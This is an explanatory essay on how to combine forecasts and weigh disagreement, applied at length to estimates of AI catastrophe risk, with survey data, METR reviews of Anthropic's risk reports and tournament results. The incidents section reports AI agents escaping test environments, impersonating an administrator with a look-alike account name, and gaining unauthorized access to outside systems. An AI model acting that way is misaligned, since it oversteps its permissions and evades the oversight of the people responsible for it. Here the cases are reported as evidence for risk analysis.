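People who hear several numerical forecasts typically average them. In eight studies with 7,334 participants, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022, *Combining Probability Forecasts*) found that people were more likely to "count" verbal forecasts than numerical ones, where counting means ending up closer to certainty than any of their advisers.

Teigen and colleagues (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, describe an example in which two advisers forecast whether a stock will rise. When both gave a probability of 60% to 69%, most people concluded that the probability was 60% to 69%. When both called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". The pattern was similar for low probabilities. After two forecasts of 30% to 39%, people stayed at 30% to 39%, but after two forecasts of "rather unlikely",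 they moved toward "quite unlikely".

If the advisers had independent evidence and the baseline was 50%, two reports of 65% would justify a credence of 78%, and two reports of 35% would justify 22%. In this case, people who hear verbal forecasts update more like the product rule, while people who hear numerical ones react too little. But the people who hear verbal forecasts don't seem to get there by thinking about the evidence. Chicago Booth's *More People Will Buy Insurance If You Reframe the Odds* reports that participants probably didn't think an additional verbal forecast gave them more new information. The researchers tested several other explanations and found no strong evidence for any of them.

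Verbal forecasts also omit the baseline, so someone who counts two reports of "likely" would become more confident even if both advisers had found evidence against the event.

Counting is right only if the advisers have separate evidence. According to Strueder and Windschitl, past research suggests that people are often insensitive to how independent their advisers are, although most of that research used numerical forecasts.

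How much harm this does depends on how people combine the reports. Suppose that five newspapers repeat one analyst's forecast of 80%, and a second analyst independently says 20%. If the baseline is 50%, the two forecasts cancel out and the right answer is 50%. Averaging all six reports gives 70%, while multiplying their odds gives 99.6%. Without the second analyst, averaging would correctly give 80%, however many newspapers repeated the forecast. Averaging therefore partly protects against counting the same evidence twice, but it also rules out any synergy.

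### From crowds to two people

The exponents that worked in the tournaments are too large for two people. We can estimate a better one from the effective number of independent sources. If the errors in a very large group have a correlation of ρ, the group is equivalent to 1/ρ independent sources. If an exponent of 3 corrects only for people having separate evidence, it implies that ρ is 1/3. Two people with that correlation count as 1.5 independent sources. If both report 70% and the baseline is 50%, they should move to 78%, whereas the crowd's exponent would take them to 93%. Even if their evidence were independent, the product rule would give only 84%.

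Two colleagues who have separate evidence and exchange probabilities will probably just average them, and so change their minds too little. If they exchange words such as "likely" instead, they may change their minds more than their evidence justifies. People who have read the same reports may make the mistake of applying the product rule without including those reports in the baseline.

It is less clear how well the tournament results apply to one-off questions that won't be settled for decades. Forecasters who answer many short-term questions build up a record, so researchers can check their calibration and choose an exponent that works. Nobody has such a record for a single distant event, and a record on other questions may be a poor guide. Lin and Chen cite geopolitical forecasting as a case where future events may differ fundamentally from past ones.

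Ungar and colleagues distinguish between personal uncertainty, which comes from what one person doesn't know, and irreducible uncertainty, which nobody in the group can remove. Extremizing can correct an average only for personal uncertainty. Experts can forecast exchange rates little better than ordinary newspaper readers, so there is not much private knowledge to combine. By contrast, somebody probably knows who will win a rigged election in an obscure country. Longer-range forecasts depend more on things that haven't happened yet, so irreducible uncertainty probably makes up a larger share of the total, which calls for less extremizing.

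The tournaments' scoring may also have favored bold forecasts. Ungar and colleagues averaged the scores over all the days a question was open, including the last ones, when the answer was often becoming clear. They also found that discounting forecasts heavily after only a couple of days usually worked best, which suggests that much of the forecasters' accuracy came from recent news. Two people who disagree about the next 20 years can't expect news to settle the question within weeks. They should base the size of their update on what each knows that the other doesn't, not on an exponent from a tournament.

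## What people who disagree about AI risk share and what they hold privately

Some researchers think advanced AI will probably wipe out humanity, and others think the chance is close to zero. Most of what either group relies on is public, and the best-known people on each side have debated one another. Combining two such people's credences requires working out which evidence both have used, which only one of them has, and whether they are likely to make the same mistakes.

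### Stating the claim

People often call their credence in an AI catastrophe "p(doom)". According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the term generally covers human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity, or the collapse of civilization, but people differ in exactly which outcomes they include. Two people can therefore give different numbers without disagreeing. Here, the claim is that by 2100 AI will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future.

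Vague wording can also hide what a single person thinks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The statements are compatible, but you can't infer a credence from either answer.

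The choice of claim also affects whether two people's evidence is independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires both AI systems powerful enough to overpower humanity and a failure to control them. One person has studied how fast AI is improving, and another has studied methods of control. They may share no data, but each has evidence about a different part of the claim, like the two agents who watched different conspirators. It's safer to pool the evidence about each part separately and then combine the parts. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also splits the probability into four components, although its figures for them are rough guesses.

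The outcome also depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. So, as with a recession, two people's separate evidence about the present is not strictly independent evidence about what will happen.

### The camps

In Field's survey, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". These are only tendencies, and many people hold some opinions from both.

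In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*. The two works set out opposing views in detail. The two groups later published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). In it, the *AI 2027* group says it expects AI to radically transform the world within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply once AIs automate AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual economic improvement like that brought by earlier technologies.

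*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI Futures Project, responds to *AI as Normal Technology*. It disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, that AI progress has strict "speed limits", and that we can keep AI safe by controlling it without aligning it (getting it to reliably pursue human values and interests). But the two groups also agree on a good deal. According to Kapoor and colleagues, alignment is still unsolved, AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and AI developers should be open to independent auditing. The groups disagree mainly about how powerful AI will become and how soon.

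*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes another community, AI ethics researchers, who study bias, fairness and accountability in AI systems already in use. Some of them argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people whom AI is harming now. This argument is about priorities, so someone who makes it may or may not have a low credence in catastrophe.

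Among well-known people, *The Economics of p(doom)* places the computer scientist Yann LeCun at the low extreme of p(doom) estimates and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy at the high extreme, with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano in between. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that several researchers and leaders in the industry now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development, so the camps don't divide neatly into people who build AI and people who criticize it. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks.

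### Published arguments

The leading writers in each camp know the other camp's arguments well. Kokotajlo has debated both Kapoor and Narayanan, and Lifland has debated Kapoor. For them, the main published arguments are shared evidence. They may still not fully understand each other, since *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

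Most AI experts have read less widely. In Field's sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AIs more capable than people. The people most concerned about AI were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. When people like these disagree, many published arguments are still private signals, because only one side knows them.

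Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the literature rather than disagreement with it. Of the respondents who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also explain some of the familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

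Field directly tested the effect of reading by randomly assigning each person one of four short passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

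Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are resistant to change. But an argument you have already considered is part of your baseline, so reading it again shouldn't move you. The test was also weak, because only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes.

The survey is more informative about where the groups differ. The table shows their average agreement with four statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

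| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups gave similar answers about self-preservation, although 70% of the academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. They disagreed much more about whether turning an AI off would work and how far existing methods could go. You would probably learn more from someone in the other camp by asking for their evidence on those two questions. The answers predate the advances of 2026, which may have changed many people's minds about existing methods.

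### Benchmarks and incidents

Test results and accident reports reach both camps at about the same time. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counts three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorized actions. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. They also impersonated an administrator by creating an account with a nearly identical name, using a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

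Cotra reports that the recent incidents and an apparent acceleration of AI progress led people in the industry to call for slowing down. Moody also finds parts of the wiki incident worrying, but objects that talk of agents "going rogue" treats them as human and obscures other important issues. Moody and the people Cotra describes are responding to many of the same facts. If they gave different credences in catastrophe, you should put the incidents in the baseline and ask what likelihood ratio each would give those incidents.

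A single publication can also change many people's forecasts at once. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. If ten of your friends changed their forecasts after reading it, METR's evidence belongs in the baseline, and their agreement adds only what they learned by checking the report separately.

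### Colleagues, authorities and selection

People also take opinions from those they work with. Roytburg and Miller looked at more than 100,000 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Among people who had written at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between people in the same field. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. If most safety researchers shared a misconception, few of them would have a co-author from ethics to correct it.

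The divide may be less severe than it sounds. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of those in the network had used terms from both fields. They left out citations and preprints, so two people who read all of each other's work would not count as connected unless they had written something together. They also compared safety researchers with ethics researchers, rather than people with high and low credences in catastrophe.

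Many arguments within AI safety have a common origin. Roytburg and Miller trace the field to a few writers, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and emphasize the influence of the effective altruism movement. Two safety researchers who give you the same reason for worrying have often learned it from the same books and essays. AI ethics draws instead on critical theory and the social study of science and technology.

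A survey from October 2022 provides some direct evidence of deference. In it, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, said whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability. They most often named themselves and Cotra. But someone who names themselves isn't necessarily independent. One forum user said that even when they seemed to have their own view, it was largely affected by the numbers Cotra and Kokotajlo had given.

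An opinion can also be partly borrowed. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends telling people exactly how you arrived at a forecast. In one of its examples, someone has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into "bio anchors", Cotra's forecasting model. If two people do this, they choose their numbers separately, but any flaw in the model's structure affects both forecasts.

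The survey was small and open to anyone. It concerned timelines rather than catastrophe, and it covered websites where worry about AI is common. Skeptics may defer to authorities of their own, but this survey can't show how often.

Selection may also make a field look more unanimous than its evidence warrants. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers, so it isn't surprising that most of them are worried. The same worry in a randomly chosen engineer would be stronger evidence. But some researchers may have joined because they had seen something persuasive, so it is still useful to ask what changed their minds.

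Selection affects Field's results too. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field invited took part. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship program, which also funded the survey. Some of the difference between the safety researchers and everyone else in the table may therefore reflect that program's outlook.

### What insiders know

AI companies have unreleased models and large internal records that outsiders can't examine. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million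 transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Nobody outside the company could have done that search. But the fourth incident happened in January, and apparently nobody at Anthropic noticed it for seven months, so during that time it had no effect on anyone's credence. An insider's private evidence is only what that insider has seen, which may be a tiny part of what the company has on file.

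All four incidents took place in tests that one outside partner had built. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence about how Claude behaves in general than four incidents in unrelated settings would be.

Companies hide information from each other as well as from the public. According to Cotra, legal and social obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's work mainly from publications. Two researchers at different companies may therefore differ more in the data they have than a safety researcher and a skeptic who both rely on public reports.

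Outside reviewers can see private evidence from more than one company. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, so readers can check most of its reasoning. In the case of its assessment of AI research at Anthropic, however, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers of that assessment have to trust METR's judgment on important points.

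Some private evidence is hard to convey even when nobody is keeping it secret. After years of training models, a researcher may have a good sense of which problems are easy to fix but be unable to explain it, just as chicken-sexers can't explain how they recognize a male chick. Such a hunch is hard to evaluate because neither you nor the researcher can easily tell how much of it comes from experience and how much from colleagues.

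People with private evidence may not know what it means. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. So an insider with a confident opinion hasn't necessarily seen something decisive.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the catastrophic risks from its own models. One of these is misalignment, meaning that a model might pursue goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit some kinds of harm. The public version acknowledges gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company but omits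 the details.

Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

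Suppose you have read only the public version and think the monitoring is fairly good. The reviewers have seen all your evidence about the monitoring and more, so if you trust their judgment, you should adopt their view of it. You should give your own view some weight only if you know something they don't, perhaps from running a similar system.

Jurkovic and colleagues agree with Anthropic about the overall risk, but this is weaker support than it may appear because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Like a second meteorologist given the same measurements as the first, they could only check whether Anthropic had interpreted its evidence correctly. Their agreement is useful to the extent that they would have objected if Anthropic had been wrong, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

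Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. If a company would block a sufficiently damaging review, you learn less from reading a favorable one. But Anthropic redacted nothing, the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments, and the published review is quite critical. So the veto probably did little to distort it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would not meet the standard of independence that the law requires of accountants. That standard is meant to prevent conflicts of interest, whereas conditional independence concerns whether two people's errors are related. But ties that create conflicts of interest could also lead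 to related errors, because people who talk every day may overlook the same things.

The case also shows why you need to state which claim you are assessing. The withheld examples changed the reviewers' view of Anthropic's monitoring but not their view that the risk was low in July, because the models' limited abilities kept it low regardless of the monitoring. The examples matter more for the claim about 2100, since weak monitoring will be more dangerous with more capable models. But they concern one company's monitoring at one time, so they should not change anyone's credence about the rest of the century very much.

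The information Anthropic withheld was bad news, but its public report contained some bad news too. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, titled *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the report, this time with access to a lot of other private data. METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews shouldn't count as fully independent, because METR wrote both about the same company.

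Reviewers can help readers update by stating which of their evidence is private. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR listed its public and nonpublic evidence separately. The public list included Anthropic's own publications, outside research and METR's measurements of the model. If you have read the items on a reviewer's public list, you can include them in the baseline and count only the rest of the reviewer's evidence as new.

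### What independence would require

Two people's opinions about AI catastrophe would be nearly independent if they had separate data, didn't rely on the same authorities, and either had reached their arguments separately or would make unrelated errors in judging them.

Private data about AI risk is divided mainly by company, so being in opposite camps doesn't in itself give two people different data. People in the same camp seldom have separate data unless they work at different companies or one has confidential access, and people in opposite camps also rely mostly on the same public facts. An academic and a safety researcher may have read different literature, but literature contains more arguments than data.

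People worried about AI risk have rarely reached their arguments independently, because so many of those arguments come from the same few writers. It's harder to tell whether skeptics reached theirs independently. Field's survey used the most common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts. Experts might repeat an objection such as "we can just turn it off" because they heard it from each other, but it's also simple enough for many people to think of it themselves.

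Two people who read the same literature can still make different errors, just as two people splitting the same restaurant bill can. But even if they each check an argument about instrumental convergence carefully, they are more likely to miss the same flaw if they have had similar training or if their friends all accept the conclusion. Both are common among people on the same side of the debate.

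People in opposite camps share fewer habits of thought about AI risk than people in the same camp. Field cites Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing AI systems, and a philosophical approach, which reasons about the limit of very advanced ones. An engineer may overlook dangers that no existing system poses, while a philosopher may overlook practical facts that would prevent them. Agreement between people with such different habits is therefore stronger evidence than agreement within a camp. This is a reason to take seriously the joint statement by the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams that alignment is unsolved, although they may have influenced each other while writing it.

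People in opposite camps also tend not to defer to the same thinkers, whereas people in the same camp often do. But both camps get many of their facts from the same few organizations, mainly the AI companies and the evaluators who work with them. If a company doesn't disclose an incident, both camps lack the same evidence. According to Moody, OpenAI seems to have known about its agents' takeover of the wiki many months before the public did.

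## Updating on an opposing estimate of AI risk

Suppose you think AI has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe by 2100, and you meet someone equally thoughtful who thinks the chance is 25%. Published estimates differ by at least this much, but they often describe different outcomes and periods.

### Recent estimates

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It also reports forecasts from four AI models, whose median for 2100 was 12.3%. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' 5% would fall to 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow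 and rise to 10% if it is rapid.

People who work on preventing catastrophes usually give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Some individuals have given even higher estimates. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

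| Who | When | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts (median) | May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people | 5% |
| Four AI models (median) | September 2026 | The same | 12.3% |
| People at the meeting (median) | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone within a decade | Over 10% |
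| Shlegeris | November 2026 | Problems with misaligned AI prevent normal life within a year | Maybe 20% |
| Irving | Cited in October 2026 | Human extinction, with no date given | About 50% |
| Williams | September 2026 | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Only the first two rows are about the same outcome. Shlegeris's figure includes major wars and collateral damage, while Hubinger's covers only outcomes in which everyone dies. LEAP's question leaves out a takeover in which most people survive. Time limits are also easy to misstate. Shendruk, who argues that numbers like Hubinger's have no data behind them, restates his as a chance of destruction by 2030, though Hubinger said "within the next decade".

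The word "catastrophic" can cover far more than LEAP's definition does. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas.

Who answers also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The researchers' median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, while the audience's median before the event was between 40% and 60%. The audience had chosen to come to an event about AI risk, just as most people at the February meeting had chosen to work on it.

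Committed skeptics often don't give a number. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx calls apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline", which suggests a low credence, but we can't tell how low. Two earlier projects by the Forecasting Research Institute collected numbers from skeptics who had studied the question.

### The tournament and the adversarial collaboration

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organizers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, but neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction.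 The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put it above 10%. People in the effective altruism community had recommended most of the concerned participants.

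For eight weeks, the participants debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
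|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

In percentage points, the gap between the medians closed by a fifth. But the concerned group's median odds fell only from 333 times the skeptics' to 208 times, which closed the gap in log-odds by 8%. Even this may overstate the effect of the discussion, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

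### Whether private evidence explains the gap

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in a passage quoted by Ethical Psychology, concludes that differences in access to information don't explain the disagreement, because so much exposure to new information would then have changed people's minds more. This is a good argument against one kind of private signal. If the skeptics had not known the arguments for concern, or the concerned group had not known the replies, eight weeks should have been enough to learn them. By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments much as the other group would have.

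The size of the gap also makes private evidence an unlikely explanation. If both groups had the same baseline, the median participants' private likelihood ratios would have to differ by a factor of 333. For example, the concerned participant might have evidence that multiplies the odds by about 18, while the skeptic has evidence that divides them by about 18. Most of the skeptics were generalists, and some admitted that technical questions were outside their expertise. They knew of alarming predictions that had proved wrong, such as those about the Y2K bug, but the concerned participants knew of these too.

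However, the researchers selected people who were likely to keep disagreeing. The skeptics had already been through months of attempted persuasion in the tournament, so anyone easily moved by the usual arguments was probably no longer in the pool. The result is weaker evidence about two people who have never discussed the subject. People also can't use eight weeks of discussion to pass on judgment built up over years of training models, or to share confidential data.

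Rosenberg and colleagues found better explanations, one of which is timing. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive tasks by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the skeptics 30%. Some of this agreement comes from the broader list of outcomes. The groups also came closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, but the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, so their odds still differed by a factor of 47.

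The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics wanted to see dangerous behavior in real systems. In Bayesian terms, the two groups had different priors and assigned different likelihood ratios to the same arguments.

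The participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would come by 2030 and bring their forecasts closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, the researchers calculated that the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. The change is small partly because someone with a credence of 0.1% can't expect to have more than a 10% chance of reaching 1%. Otherwise, their expected future credence would be above 0.1%.

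Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On three tests of language models, the experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while the superforecasters gave 9%, 7% and 20%. If the three tests were independent, these results would favor the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of 17. The true factor is smaller, because one surprising advance can raise scores on all three. The results are also stronger evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive than about whether people will be able to control it.

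### Combining 1% and 25%

Your credence of 1% corresponds to odds of 1/99, and your peer's 25% to odds of 1/3. If you both mean the same outcome by the same date, agree on a baseline, and have conditionally independent private evidence, then you should both adopt the product of these odds, 1/297, divided by the baseline odds.

| Baseline | Likelihood ratio of your evidence | Likelihood ratio of your peer's evidence | New credence |
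|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 66 | 40% |
| 1% | 1 | 33 | 25% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 6.3 | 6% |
| 25% | 0.03 | 1 | 1% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.3% |

If the baseline is 0.5%, you and your peer have both found evidence that AI is dangerous. Yours doubled the odds and your peer's multiplied them by 66, so combining the two puts your credence above either of your estimates. Your private evidence supports your peer's side, even if you call yourself a skeptic because your estimate is only 1%.

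If the shared evidence alone supports an estimate of 1%, your report of 1% gives your peer no new information, because either you have no private evidence or what you have cancels out. Your peer should therefore stay at 25%. You should move all the way to 25%, even if you are the better judge, because only your peer has private evidence that shifts the estimate.

The same reasoning works in your favor if the baseline is 25%. Your peer's private evidence has not moved them from the baseline, while yours has divided the odds by 33, so your peer should come down to 1%. If the baseline is 50%, you have both found evidence against a catastrophe. Your peer's 25% is lower than what the shared evidence supports, so you should go from 1% to 0.3%, even though your peer's estimate is higher than yours.

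With a baseline of 5%, your evidence and your peer's point in opposite directions and nearly cancel. Your peer's is slightly stronger, so you both end up at 6%, slightly above the baseline. Averaging would give 13% in every row, which agrees with the product rule only if the baseline is about 2.2%.

In every row, your peer's likelihood ratio is 33 times yours. The baseline changes how that factor is divided between the two of you, but your private evidence and your peer's must together account for all of it. The division is even when the baseline is about 5.5%, where your peer needs evidence that multiplies the odds by 5.7 and you need evidence that divides them by 5.7. Each is about as strong as the result of a test that is right 85% of the time.

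An employee of an AI company might have private evidence that strong. Two people who rely on the same public reports probably don't, unless they have judged the arguments separately and count those judgments as evidence. If you can't say what your private evidence is, you and your peer probably disagree about the baseline.

### Updating on a whole camp

You may know that many people share your peer's view. Suppose the baseline is 5% and 100 concerned people all report 25%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to only 1.98 independent sources under the effective-number formula. Their combined likelihood ratio is then about 39, which would raise your credence from 1% to 28%. If you treated all 100 as independent, the ratio would be about 10 to the power 80, and you would have to be almost certain of catastrophe.

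The same adjustment applies to your own camp. If 100 skeptics with the same correlation all report 1%, and the two camps' errors are unrelated, the combined credence is 7%, close to the 6% for one person from each camp. With only five skeptics and 100 concerned people, it would be 11%. So once each side has a few people, the number on each side matters very little.

Nobody has measured these correlations, and they affect the answer a lot. With a correlation of 0.8 among the concerned people, you would move from 1% to 9% instead of 28%. Rosenberg and colleagues found some evidence that people rely on the judgment of others in their own camp. For each group, one of the most informative questions about the future was whether their peers would change their minds. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of surprising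 new information. That would be reasonable, but a single piece of news could then move many people who have never examined it.

### When you can't agree on a baseline

Suppose you think the shared literature supports a credence of 2%, and your private evidence has lowered yours to 1%. Your peer thinks the same literature supports 20%, and their private evidence has raised their credence to 25%. As with different priors, dividing each person's odds by their own baseline odds gives the likelihood ratio of their private evidence, which is about 0.5 for you and 1.33 for your peer. After you exchange these ratios, your credence rises to 1.3% and your peer's falls to 14%. You have now pooled all your private evidence, and the remaining difference comes from how each of you reads the literature.

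You could try to reduce that difference by comparing your judgments of particular arguments. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", which break the question of AI risk into smaller ones. In a simple version, your original 1% and your peer's 25% might come from your answers to three questions.

| Question | You | Your peer |
|---|---|---|
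| Will AI far surpass people by 2100? | 90% | 90% |
| If so, will people lose control of it? | 10% | 40% |
| If so, will the result be catastrophic and permanent? | 11% | 70% |
| All three | 1% | 25% |

If you discuss the second question and both settle on 20%, your total becomes 2% and your peer's becomes 13%. Your peer's total is now about 6 times yours instead of 25 times, and the remaining disagreement is about whether people could recover. This works best if you each assessed the arguments separately, because each assessment is then a private signal, like the two meteorologists' readings of the same data.

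But the choice of questions can favor one side. Skeptics in the adversarial collaboration said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and a concerned participant replied that many things would have to go right for it to survive. If you list ten conditions, give each an 80% chance and multiply, the chance of catastrophe is 11% if catastrophe requires all ten, but 89% if survival does.

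If you still disagree, you could average 1.3% and 14%, which gives just under 8%. This is the right credence if one of you has read the literature correctly and you think each of you is equally likely to be that person. If you have a reason to trust one reading more, you can give it more weight.

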